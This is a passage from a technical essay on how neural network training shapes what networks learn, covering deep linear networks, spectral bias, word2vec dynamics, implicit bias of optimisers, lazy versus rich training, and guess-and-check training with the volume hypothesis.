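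Saxe and colleagues connect this to the false beliefs that children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones. Some psychologists regard such beliefs as evidence against associationism, because a learner who steadily accumulates associations should not acquire ones it never experienced. The deep linear network is a counterexample, since it can produce false beliefs of this kind while learning only by small corrections of error in an unchanging environment. This does not show that children acquire them in the same way.

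### What the data supply and what training supplies

The modes come from the data. The table alone determines that animals contrast with plants, which properties belong to that contrast, and that it is stronger than the contrast between canary and salmon. Giving the salmon wings and the canary gills would change the modes but leave the equations the same.

The data also determine whether the network finds a category at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a group of items that share a set of properties, hidden in a larger collection with random properties. The network begins to recover the category when its coherence exceeds 1:

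coherence = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f).

Here p is the probability of a property inside the category and q is its probability elsewhere. The category has Kₒ items and K_f properties, out of Nₒ and N_f in the whole collection. In a collection of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with p = 60% and q = 20%, the network can find a category of 40 items and 40 properties, which has a coherence of 1.26, but misses one of 30 items and 30 properties, which has a coherence of 0.71.

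The hidden layer and gradient descent produce the order in which the modes appear, their abruptness and the temporary errors. The strongest mode takes 0.83τ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, whatever its starting strength. Lowering the starting strength from 0.01 to 0.000001 lengthens the wait before this rise from 0.64τ to 2.4τ. Depth alone can therefore cause long periods of little apparent change followed by quick changes, without any change in the data.

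The hidden layer makes the network learn strong modes first, but the data determine which modes are strong. In Saxe and colleagues' model of hierarchical data, properties pass down a family tree, with a small chance of changing at each branch. They proved that broad distinctions then have larger singular values than fine ones, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates one bird from another. They also constructed hierarchies in which a middle or low level has the largest singular values. The network therefore learns broad distinctions first only when the data make those modes the strongest.

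Both networks end with the same function, which fits all 28 entries of the table perfectly, so the final fit can't explain why only one of them temporarily learned a false association. Pasquinelli and Joler's description of a function built up by gradual mechanical adjustment can't explain this either, because the description is true of both networks. We need the equations for the two layers to explain the difference.

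The course of learning matters even if both networks would eventually reach the same fit, because training often stops before the fit is perfect. If it stopped at 1.8τ in our example, starting from a strength of 0.01, the deep network would give the canary a score of 0.57 for flying and 0.30 for swimming. The single-layer network would give it 0.83 and 0.

The two networks also differ in how they extend a new property to other items. Suppose we teach the deep network that the canary has some new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. Saxe and colleagues showed that another item's score for the property then depends on how similar its hidden representation is to the canary's. When the network has learned only what all items have in common, every item gets the same score as the canary. Once it has separated animals from plants, the salmon gets a score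 of 1 and the oak 0.21. At the end of training, the salmon gets 0.37 and the oak 0.14. The single-layer network would always give both of them 0, because each item has its own weights and only the canary's would change.

Order and temporary errors can also arise without depth. The contrast with a single layer depends on the assumption that the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that the inputs are correlated because the canary and the salmon share an "animal" unit, in addition to each having its own. When a single-layer network learns that the salmon swims, its first step strengthens the weight from the shared unit, which also raises the score for "canary swims". Later steps remove this false association by bringing the score back to zero.

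### Smooth patterns before strong ones

Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with an earlier simulation of a non-linear network that learned about animals and plants. That network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another. The resemblance is encouraging, but they judged it by comparing two diagrams by eye. Other researchers have looked more directly for an order of learning in non-linear networks.

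Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles between 0 and 1, and the fastest completed 50. They trained it on 200 evenly spaced points from the curve. The network learned the slow waves first when all the waves had the same height, and also when the fastest wave was ten times as high as the slowest.

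In the second experiment, the fast waves were stronger in the data, but the network still learned the slow waves first. Researchers use the term "spectral bias" both for a tendency to learn the strongest components first and for a tendency to learn the smoothest first, and this experiment shows that the two are different. The deep linear network learns the strongest associations in the data first, whereas this ReLU network learns the smoothest components first, even though the data alone do not favour them.

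Rahaman and colleagues suggest a reason based on the size of the weights. A ReLU network needs steep straight pieces to follow a fast wave, but its weights limit how steep those pieces can be, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually. They observed that the weights grew as the network learned faster waves. However, this limit doesn't predict exactly when the network will learn each wave.

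They also tested the idea by training the network to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit, with a wave added to the target values as noise. Slow waves worsened the best result on held-out images, but fast waves hardly affected it because the network learned to distinguish the digits before it learned the noise. The error on held-out images then rose as the network began to fit the noise, so stopping early would have produced a better classifier. This evidence is indirect because measuring the frequencies directly is impractical for inputs with 784 numbers.

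Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) connected spectral bias to something like the modes of the linear network in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. They proved that training splits into separate patterns over the inputs, each learned at its own rate. If the rates of two patterns are 1 and 0.1, then after three units of time 5% of the first pattern's error remains and 74% of the second's, whatever the initial errors were. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, smoother patterns are learned faster.

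The kernel depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the target values, which would explain why making the fast waves taller didn't change their place in the order. The analysis applies to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends these results to new inputs and to networks with convolutional layers, but only where the kernel describes training well.

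Whether a pattern counts as smooth for the network also depends partly on the data. Rahaman and colleagues found that fast waves become easier to learn when the data lie on a surface with a complicated shape. A function that varies slowly across the whole input space may still change quickly along such a surface.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples of each category. Overall smoothness would therefore be a poor description of what distinguishes the classifiers that generalise better.

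### Word embeddings

The four-item example is artificial, but word2vec, mentioned in the second section, is also a linear network with two layers. It learns each word's list of numbers, or embedding, by predicting nearby words. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved a closely related model.

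They replaced the loss with a simpler function that is nearly the same when the embeddings are small, and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. They also used one set of embeddings where word2vec uses two. Training then amounts to approximating a table M with an entry for every pair of words:

M = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)].

P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_iP_j is what it would be if the words occurred independently. A pair gets 0 if it occurs together exactly as often as expected by chance, 1 if it occurs together three times as often, and −2 if it never occurs together.

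The modes of this table develop as they do in the deep linear network. A mode of strength λ develops in a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/ε), where ε is now the small starting variance of the embeddings in that direction. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the strongest modes corresponded to recognisable topics. The words closest to the strongest mode were mostly people's names, and the next two modes concerned government and geography. By the hundredth mode, the words had no obvious connection.

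The researchers then tested the embeddings on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", where the answer is "queen". The usual method is to add and subtract embeddings, which works if the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman". The models aren't trained to make these differences match. Each model had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and represented each word with 200 numbers.

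| Method | Analogies correct |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Karkada and colleagues' trained model | 65.1% |
| Best 200-dimensional approximation of M, computed directly | 66.3% |
| Best 200-dimensional approximation of the PMI table, computed directly | 8.4% |

The third row supports the statistical description of learning, because embeddings calculated from word counts, without gradual training, are almost as good as word2vec's. The information needed to complete analogies must therefore be in the statistics of the text, and anyone who knows which table to approximate can extract it.

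But the last row shows that the choice of table matters. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of P_ij/(P_iP_j). The PMI table would minimise word2vec's loss exactly if the size of the embeddings were unlimited, yet embeddings made by approximating it fail at analogies. The logarithm becomes hugely negative for pairs that rarely occur together, and a squared-error approximation uses most of its capacity to fit them. Karkada and colleagues add that the ideal solution is very far from what gradient descent reaches in a limited time. Knowing the best-fitting function is therefore not enough to predict what a small, trained model learns.

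Associations between words also change during training, much like the false association in the four-item example. Karkada and colleagues examined groups of about 30 word pairs with the same relation, such as "went" and "going". A few strong modes accounted for most of the difference the pairs shared. This shared difference became clearer as the model learned those modes, then less clear as later modes added more variation between the pairs. The loss of clarity doesn't always reduce the analogy score, because the embeddings of different words also move further apart, so the right answer may still be the closest.

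The order of learning can depend on the choice of loss as well as on the data and the depth of the network, so it can differ even for the same text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model that predicts the next word. With a squared loss that weights the errors suitably, the model learns all the modes at the same time.

### How far later work relaxes the assumptions

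Simon and colleagues expect a general theory to develop from solvable cases, including deep linear networks, and compare their role to that of the harmonic oscillator in physics. They say the field still has no unified framework that explains how networks learn. How much we can learn about other networks from the linear solution depends on its assumptions.

Saxe and colleagues assume small, roughly equal starting weights in both layers, with little interaction between the modes. Their solution doesn't cover a network that already knows a lot when training begins. Karkada and colleagues showed that random starting weights quickly line up with the modes if they are small enough, although part of their argument is not yet rigorously proved. In their experiments, the formula also worked well with the larger starting weights that word2vec normally uses. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) describes the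 exact dynamics of deep linear networks across the lazy and rich regimes, which differ in how much the internal representations change.

The assumption of uncorrelated inputs suits a list of items with one input unit each, but not photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) allows correlated inputs of a restricted kind. The paper uses items that vary in two ways, such as shape and colour, and examines whether the network represents the difference between a square and a circle in the same way for red and blue items. The word analogies depend on the same kind of consistency.

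In their model, the growth rate of a mode depends on its current strength, as before, but also on the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. A pattern that is strong in the targets can therefore appear late if the inputs hardly vary along it. At the end of training, the agreement between the two differences is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where 1 means that they are parallel. For the inputs, νₓ compares the strength of the pattern that mixes shape and colour with the strength of the pattern for shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the targets. If both ratios are 0.25, α is 0.6. If either is zero, α is 1, so clean labels are enough to produce perfect agreement even when the inputs are messy. The starting weights don't affect this final value, but their scale determines how high α rises during training.

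Yang and colleagues reach this solution by assuming that the output layer adjusts instantly to changes in the hidden layer and that the data have a particular symmetry. They also extend the analysis to deeper linear networks, where α is higher.

The remaining assumption is that the units are linear. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) approaches ReLU networks by calculating the dynamics of linear networks, or of modules built from them. Yang and colleagues analyse non-linear networks of infinite width. With the error function, a smooth S-shaped activation, the network stays close to the linear theory. With ReLU, the agreement between the two differences depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Both activation functions lower the agreement from its value just before the non-linear step. The researchers found evidence of the same reduction in two large trained models, the image model DINOv3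 and the language model Gemma 4.

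## Changing the training procedure while the data stay the same

In the four-item example, the deep linear network and the single-layer network learned associations in different orders but ended with the same function. When many functions fit the data, the training procedure can also change the final function. The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 from the first section is the simplest case, and the same mechanism appears in larger models.

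### One equation with two unknowns

With inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5, gradient descent from zero moves along the line w₂ = 2w₁ to the perfect fit (1, 2). This is the shortest perfect fit, with a Euclidean length of √5 ≈ 2.24, because the path from zero meets the line of solutions at a right angle. Gerbelot and colleagues give the same argument for any number of weights. Every step is a linear combination of the training inputs, and only one perfect fit is such a combination.

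Now suppose we write each weight as a difference of squares, w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂², and train the four new numbers by gradient descent. The model can still represent every linear function of the two inputs. All four numbers start at the same value α, so both weights start at zero.

By the chain rule, the gradient for u₁ is the gradient for w₁ multiplied by 2u₁, so u₁ grows in proportion to its size, like money earning compound interest. Its growth rate is proportional to its input, so u₂ has twice the growth rate of u₁. By the time u₁² has grown by a factor of G, u₂² has grown by a factor of G². Meanwhile, v₁ and v₂ shrink and soon become negligible.

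With α = 0.01, both squares start at 0.0001. To fit the example, w₂ has to reach almost 2.5, which means growing by a factor of about 25,000. The factor for w₁ is the square root of that, about 158, so w₁ only reaches 0.016. Larger starting values leave less room for this difference in growth:

| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
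| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 | 0.155 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 | 0.016 |

Every row fits the training example perfectly. As α approaches zero, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values (2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2)). The association between the first input and the target almost disappears, even though all rows share the same data, loss and set of possible functions.

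Gerbelot and colleagues derive the general rule. If training with very small steps reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises the sum of α²q(wᵢ/α²) over all weights, where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z sinh⁻¹(z/2).

For large α this function behaves like a square, and for small α it comes close to an absolute value. However, α may have to be extremely small. If the equation were w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 5, the two weights would grow at similar rates, and α = 0.01 would lead to about (1.30, 3.36). Bringing w₁ down to 0.016 would require an α of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. With three or more layers instead of two, a much larger α is enough.

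Starting with small weights helps only if the target suits it. Gerbelot and colleagues trained models on 100 noisy examples of a target that depends on only 5 of 1,000 inputs. Models that started with small weights predicted new examples well, while those that started with large weights did badly. Small initial weights favor solutions with few non-zero weights, which would not help if the target depended about equally on all 1,000 inputs.

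### Classifiers and the widest margin

Unlike squared error, the usual loss for classifiers can't reach zero. This logistic loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score for the correct category, and it keeps falling as s grows. If a linear classifier can separate two categories without error, gradient descent can lower the loss forever by enlarging the weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change which category the classifier predicts, so only their direction matters for accuracy.

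In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the direction of a linear classifier's weights approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training example, even though the loss contains no term for distance. The proof requires separable data, a loss with an exponential tail and a sufficiently small fixed step size. The starting weights don't affect the limiting direction, whereas in linear regression they determine which perfect fit training reaches.

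Each example affects the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−s), where s is its score. If two examples have scores of 5 and 6, the one with the lower score has about 2.7 times the influence. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 50 and 60, and the ratio is about 22,000. The examples closest to the boundary then determine almost all further change in the weights.

Training approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. For two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), that should both get positive scores, this direction has w₂/w₁ = 0.5. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps on the loss e^(−s), the exact solution is w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t), where t is the training time.

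| Training time | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Predicted category of the new input (−0.56, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.774 | positive |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.600 | positive |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.550 | negative |
| 10¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.525 | negative |

The classifier classifies both training examples correctly throughout, but its prediction for the new input changes when the loss is already tiny. Soudry and colleagues proved that in general the loss falls like 1/t, while the direction's distance from its limit falls only like 1/log t for almost all datasets. They suggest this helps explain why further training can improve a classifier after its training error has reached zero, even while its loss on held-out data rises.

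Vardi connects the result to long-standing statistical bounds showing that classifiers with a large margin generalise well. Together, the result and the bounds almost completely explain why linear classifiers generalise. The data determine whether a wide margin exists, gradient descent finds it, and the bound extends the explanation to new examples. A different optimiser finds a different margin. According to Soudry and colleagues, coordinate descent with small steps maximises the margin relative to the sum of absolute weights. For a single positive example at (1, 2), gradient descent ends in the direction (1, 2) and coordinate descent in the direction (0, 1), so only gradient descent gives a positive score to (1, 0).

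Theorists have extended part of this beyond linear classifiers. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports the same limit for fully connected deep linear networks with the exponential loss. *Position* describes an extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, the margin, adjusted for weight size, kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data. The theory predicts this growth, but the experiments don't establish that the networks reached the widest possible margin.

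Late training can also change a network's internal organisation. Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues found in 2020. At the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer represents all examples of a category in nearly the same way, and the category averages are equally far apart. If the collapse were complete, that layer would no longer represent cats as closer to dogs than to trucks.

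### Low rank in tables of associations

Many associations form a table, such as those between items and properties in the previous section. In matrix completion, a model learns from some of the entries and has to predict the rest. The rank of a table is the number of modes needed to write it. In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if one row is (2, 4) and the next begins with 3, its second entry must be 6. A 100-by-100 table of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 free parameters.

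In 2017, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks, W = W₂W₁, to complete such tables. With small steps and a start close to zero, the networks tended to find low-rank tables, although nothing limited their rank. The researchers conjectured that training minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a table's singular values and the counterpart for tables of the sum of absolute weights. They proved this under a restrictive condition on the measurements.

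Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, showed that the same theorem holds for any number of layers, so depth shouldn't matter if the nuclear norm is the whole explanation. They then tried to recover 100-by-100 tables of rank 5 and rank 10. All the networks did well with many known entries, but with few, those with three or four layers were much more accurate than those with two. When entries were scarce, the networks also found tables with a lower effective rank (a continuous measure of how many singular values matter) rather than the smallest nuclear norm.

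They traced the effect of depth to the growth of the singular values. In a network with N layers, a singular value σ grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N), other things being equal. With one layer, a singular value 100 times as large as another grows at the same rate. With two layers it grows 100 times as fast, with three about 460 times as fast, and with four 1,000 times as fast. A deeper network can therefore fit the known entries with a few large singular values before the small ones have grown.

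In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) proved the conjecture that no norm describes what training minimises. They used a two-by-two table with 1 in the top right and bottom left, 0 in the bottom right, and an unknown number x in the top left. Any value of x fits the known entries perfectly. The nuclear norm and other common norms are smallest at x = 0, and every norm grows without limit as x does. The rank is always 2, but the table gets closer to rank 1 as x grows. At x = 10, for example, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1.

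Training with very small steps pushes x towards infinity in half of all random starts. The determinant of the table is x times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two entries, which should both be 1. Razin and Cohen showed that the determinant's sign can't change during training. If it starts positive, then once those two entries are close to 1, x times the bottom-right entry must stay above about 1. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, x must exceed about 100, and as that entry approaches 0, x grows without limit.

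The theorem holds for two or more layers, with starting weights balanced between the layers. If the known 0 were a small number such as 0.01, x would stay finite but still end far from the value that minimises the norm. The proof assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen proved for one kind of starting point in two-layer networks and observed in experiments with deeper ones. They also trained models that represent tables with more than two dimensions. These models correspond to a type of non-linear network, and they also tended towards low rank. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) gives a theoretical account of that tendency.

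In this model, the result shows that Wilson's idea of a soft preference for simple functions can't be expressed as a penalty on any norm of the learned table. Some measure of rank might still work, so the result doesn't show that the preference lies outside statistical theory. Razin and Cohen also stress that such a preference comes from the optimiser and model together. The difference of squares shows this too, since it changed the solution while gradient descent stayed the same.

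### Training with and without feature learning

The scale of a network can also determine whether its internal representations change. If the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the parameters but can be a complicated function of x. Training it with squared error is linear regression whose fixed features are the gradients at initialization. The neural tangent kernel from the previous section is the dot product of these features for two inputs, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

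Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that very wide networks with the usual starting scale behave this way. In 2019, Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues found that a large enough scale has the same effect even when the network isn't wide. They called such training lazy. Researchers call training rich when the internal representations change substantially.

The difference-of-squares model has both regimes. In the calculation by Gerbelot and colleagues, each weight w responds to the gradient at a rate proportional to √(w² + 4α⁴). With α = 10, this factor starts at 200 for both weights and is still almost exactly 200 at the end. With α = 0.01, it starts at 0.0002 for both weights and ends at 0.016 for w₁ and 2.49 for w₂. After training, w₂ is about 158 times as responsive as w₁, so training has changed how the model would learn from the next example.

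Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the same transition in a non-linear network. They trained a student network with 200 ReLU units to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with 3 units on two-dimensional inputs, and multiplied the student's output by a constant α. The student's weights grew considerably and gathered around the teacher's three directions when α was 0.1, but hardly moved when α was 30, even though the loss fell. With a large α, tiny changes in the weights are enough to correct the output, so the hidden units don't have to change direction.

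The regime affects how many examples a network needs. Theory based on fixed features often greatly overestimates that number for real networks. When a target depends on only a few directions in the input, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than kernel methods. But Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (further training on a narrower task) is close to lazy. A single model's training may therefore include both regimes.

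Pasquinelli and Joler's account of small adjustments to a function suits lazy training quite well. In lazy training, the features are fixed, and the kernel determines which perfect fit the adjustments reach. In rich training, the adjustments also change the features. Pasquinelli and Joler don't distinguish the two kinds of training.

### Step size and curvature

The loss in the first section's one-weight example was (2w − 6)², which has a curvature of 8. A step of size η multiplies the distance from the best weight by 1 − 8η. At η = 0.05 the factor is 0.6 and the weight settles. At η = 0.25 it is −1, so the weight jumps back and forth forever, and at η = 0.3 it is −1.4 and the jumps grow. In general, gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η.

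Real losses aren't quadratic, and their curvature changes during training. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the examples at every step. The sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed there. The sharpness would therefore settle at about 100 with a step size of 0.02, and at about 20 with a step size of 0.1. The researchers called this the edge of stability.

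According to Simon and colleagues, the weights don't diverge because oscillations in a steep direction push the network towards flatter regions. For example, training might adjust both a and w to reduce a loss of ½aw². Each step lowers a by ½ηw², where η is the step size. This has little effect while w is close to zero, but if a becomes too large for the step size, w starts to swing widely and a falls until the swings die down.

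In 2025, Cohen and colleagues described the whole training path with a central flow, a smooth path that follows the gradient with an added penalty on curvature. It closely matched the training of realistic networks with several optimisers. The step size therefore acts partly as a penalty that isn't written into the loss. The match holds when every step uses the full dataset, which is rare in practice. Simon and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how flatter regions affect the features a network learns, or why they sometimes improve generalisation.

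### Adam and Muon

Most large models are trained with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Gerbelot and colleagues explain that optimisers can differ in how they measure the length of a step. If length is Euclidean, the steepest step follows the gradient. If length is the sum of the absolute changes, the steepest step changes only one parameter, as in coordinate descent. If length is the largest single change, the steepest step changes every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

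Adam, the standard optimiser for language models for much of the past decade, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. When fitting w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the gradient for w₂ is always twice that for w₁, but the division cancels this difference. Starting from zero, Adam therefore changes both weights equally and ends at about (1.67, 1.67). For the new input (1, 0), the weights found by gradient descent, coordinate descent and Adam give outputs of 1, 0 and 1.67 respectively.

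Muon is a newer optimiser that treats the weights of a layer as a table and makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. A table with one row has only one singular value, so Muon would end at (1, 2), like gradient descent. Muon makes more difference in the four-item example. If we train the single-layer network with very small steps and leave out Muon's averaging over time, all modes grow at the same speed, so the weakest finish first, at time 1, and the strongest last, at time 2.65.

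The network learns to tell the canary from the salmon before it has fully learned what animals have in common, so its score for "canary swims" drops to −0.26 at time 1 before returning to zero. Under gradient descent, this score stays at zero in the single-layer network and rises temporarily in the deep one.

These calculations show that an optimiser can change both the temporary and the final associations, but they don't show how large the effect is in a language model. Soudry and colleagues remark that Adam changes the implicit bias they found for gradient descent. Simon and colleagues call it "fundamentally unclear" why Adam and Muon consistently outperform plain stochastic gradient descent on language models, but they cite 2025 work that links optimiser settings to how far a trained network can be compressed. If that link holds widely, it matters for Wilson's statistical account, because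 his bound gives a stronger guarantee for a network that compresses to a smaller size.

### The programme of learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe training as physics describes motion, by predicting average quantities such as the loss, the sharpness or the strength of a mode. They want predictions that experiments could contradict, and they prefer accurate averages to worst-case guarantees. Like Pasquinelli and Joler, they compare deep learning to the steam engine before thermodynamics, but they think a comparable theory of deep learning is coming.

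They cite five kinds of evidence:

- Researchers can solve some simplified models exactly, including deep linear networks and networks with fixed features.
- Limits such as infinite width make large networks easier to analyse and revealed the difference between lazy and rich training.
- Some measurements follow simple laws. Test loss, for instance, falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation.
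- Theorists can separate the effects of some settings, so engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one.
- Different systems often behave alike. In one comparison, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The last kind of evidence counts against the rest of this section, because if networks reach similar solutions whatever their architecture and training, the data probably determine much of what they learn. The two-weight example is consistent with this, since adding a second training example, such as inputs (1, 0) with a target of 1, would leave only one perfect fit. The training procedure matters most when the data rule out the fewest solutions, as when Arora and colleagues provided few entries. Large models may also be less similar than they look, since Simon and colleagues note that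 their similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

The paper concedes that researchers have precisely characterised the tendency towards simple functions only in very specific settings. Nobody knows whether deep networks in general minimise some measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights or the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The paper also concedes that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in the laws for test loss, and that there is no general solvable model that is non-linear in both its inputs and its parameters. It also argues for a research programme, and several of its 14 authors produced results that it counts as evidence.

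Simon and colleagues see statistical theory as complementary to their own approach. They accept its two broad answers: deep learning is biased towards simple functions that generalise well, and having very many parameters makes optimisation easier. But they object that these answers don't specify how a network comes to have the bias, and they expect the explanation to depend on particular properties of networks and natural data. Wilson's bound doesn't specify how the bias arises either.

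### Unequal tuning and unequal stopping points

Comparisons between optimisers can mislead when one has made more progress than the other. Suppose two researchers each train the two-weight model from zero with ten steps of gradient descent on half the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the model reaches (0.999, 1.998). With a step size of 0.01, it reaches only (0.40, 0.80), and its output for (1, 0) is 0.40 instead of 1. Both models are on the same path to the same solution, and the remaining difference would disappear with more training. Someone who compared them after ten steps might wrongly conclude that small steps produce smaller weights and weaker associations.

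Comparing optimisers at a single learning rate causes the same problem, because a good rate for one may be far too low for another. The best rate for a given optimiser can also change with other settings. Simon and colleagues report that when the number of examples per step quadruples, the learning rate should also about quadruple for stochastic gradient descent, but only about double for optimisers like Adam. With the standard way of scaling weights, the best learning rate also falls as networks get wider, so a researcher who varies the width and keeps the rate fixed may mistake an effect of poor tuning for an effect of width.

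Zero training error isn't a sufficient stopping rule either. In the table for the two-example classifier, the predicted category of the new input changed as one optimiser reduced the loss from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, even though training accuracy was perfect throughout. Two optimisers stopped at those different losses could therefore produce classifiers that disagree about that input, even if both were approaching the same margin. According to Zhao, late training mostly increases the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction, so researchers should compare the direction or the margin as well as the loss.

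Matching the training loss removes some of these errors, and so does trying several learning rates for each optimiser. Razin and Cohen used a stricter method because their theory concerns very small steps and starting weights. For each depth, they kept reducing both until a further reduction made no visible difference. That suits a test of a theoretical limit, but it removes any effect of large steps, which is part of what an engineer's choice of learning rate contributes. To measure what an optimiser contributes in practice, researchers have to treat the learning rate as part of the procedure and report how the learned structure changes with it.

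## Replacing gradient descent with random guessing

Comparing two optimisers shows only how they differ. To test how much of a network's success depends on having an optimiser at all, researchers can remove it. They draw every weight at random, check whether the network fits the training examples, and repeat until they find a network that fits. This brute-force procedure, called guess and check, uses no slopes and no information from failed draws. If the networks it finds are accurate on new examples, gradient descent isn't necessary for that accuracy.

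### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks with guess and check and several other methods that don't use gradients. Their proposed explanation of why such methods can work, the volume hypothesis, is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more of the parameter space than those that don't, so almost any search will end at a good one. The inductive bias would then come mainly from the architecture, which determines the function each setting computes.

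The two-weight example, with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, has no useful bias of this kind. Suppose we draw both weights uniformly at random between −5 and 5 and keep the pairs that come very close to fitting. The output for the new input (1, 0) is w₁, which is spread evenly from −5 to 5 among these pairs, whereas gradient descent from zero always gives an output of 1.

Writing each weight as a difference of squares, w = u² − v², changes how much of the parameter space each function takes up. If we draw u and v uniformly between −1 and 1, w lands within 0.01 of zero in 3.5% of draws, compared with 1% if we draw w itself uniformly from that range. Ten weights all land that close to zero about 270,000 times as often with the difference of squares. Both models can represent the same functions, but even before any training, those that nearly ignore many inputs take up far more space in the difference-of-squares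 model.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two others. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, and the researchers attributed this largely to the geometry of the loss. However, one of the two non-gradient methods still guided its search by solving least-squares problems to choose a direction at each step, and guess and check removes that guidance too.

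In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object to treating volume as the basic explanation. Whether a parameter setting generalises well depends on the true labels of new examples, so the same region of parameter space can be good for one task and bad for another. They consider a preference for simple functions more fundamental because the network has it whatever the task. If the task is also simple, this preference leads to good solutions occupying a large volume.

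### Why the experiments stay small

If a random network matched each of n binary labels by chance, it would fit all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. Finding a fit would take about 65,000 draws for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. A computer testing a million networks per second would need about 72 minutes for 32 examples and 585,000 years for 64. With ten categories instead of two, 30 examples would take 10³⁰ draws.

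Real networks can do better than this if random weights already favour the kind of function that the labels follow, but they can also do worse. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, note that random networks may tend to give every input the same label. Such a network never fits a training set with both categories. Their experiments with guess and check stopped at 32 training images.

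### Random networks favour simple functions

Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others. Pakman and colleagues summarise the evidence for this. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that the probability of drawing a function at random varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. In 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues found that most of an untrained network's parameter space corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low.

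Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler, returning each function that fits the data about as often as random drawing would. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this argument requires infinitely wide networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which Mingard's group published in its final form in 2025, includes a more direct test. Moving networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened their preference for simple functions and made generalisation worse.

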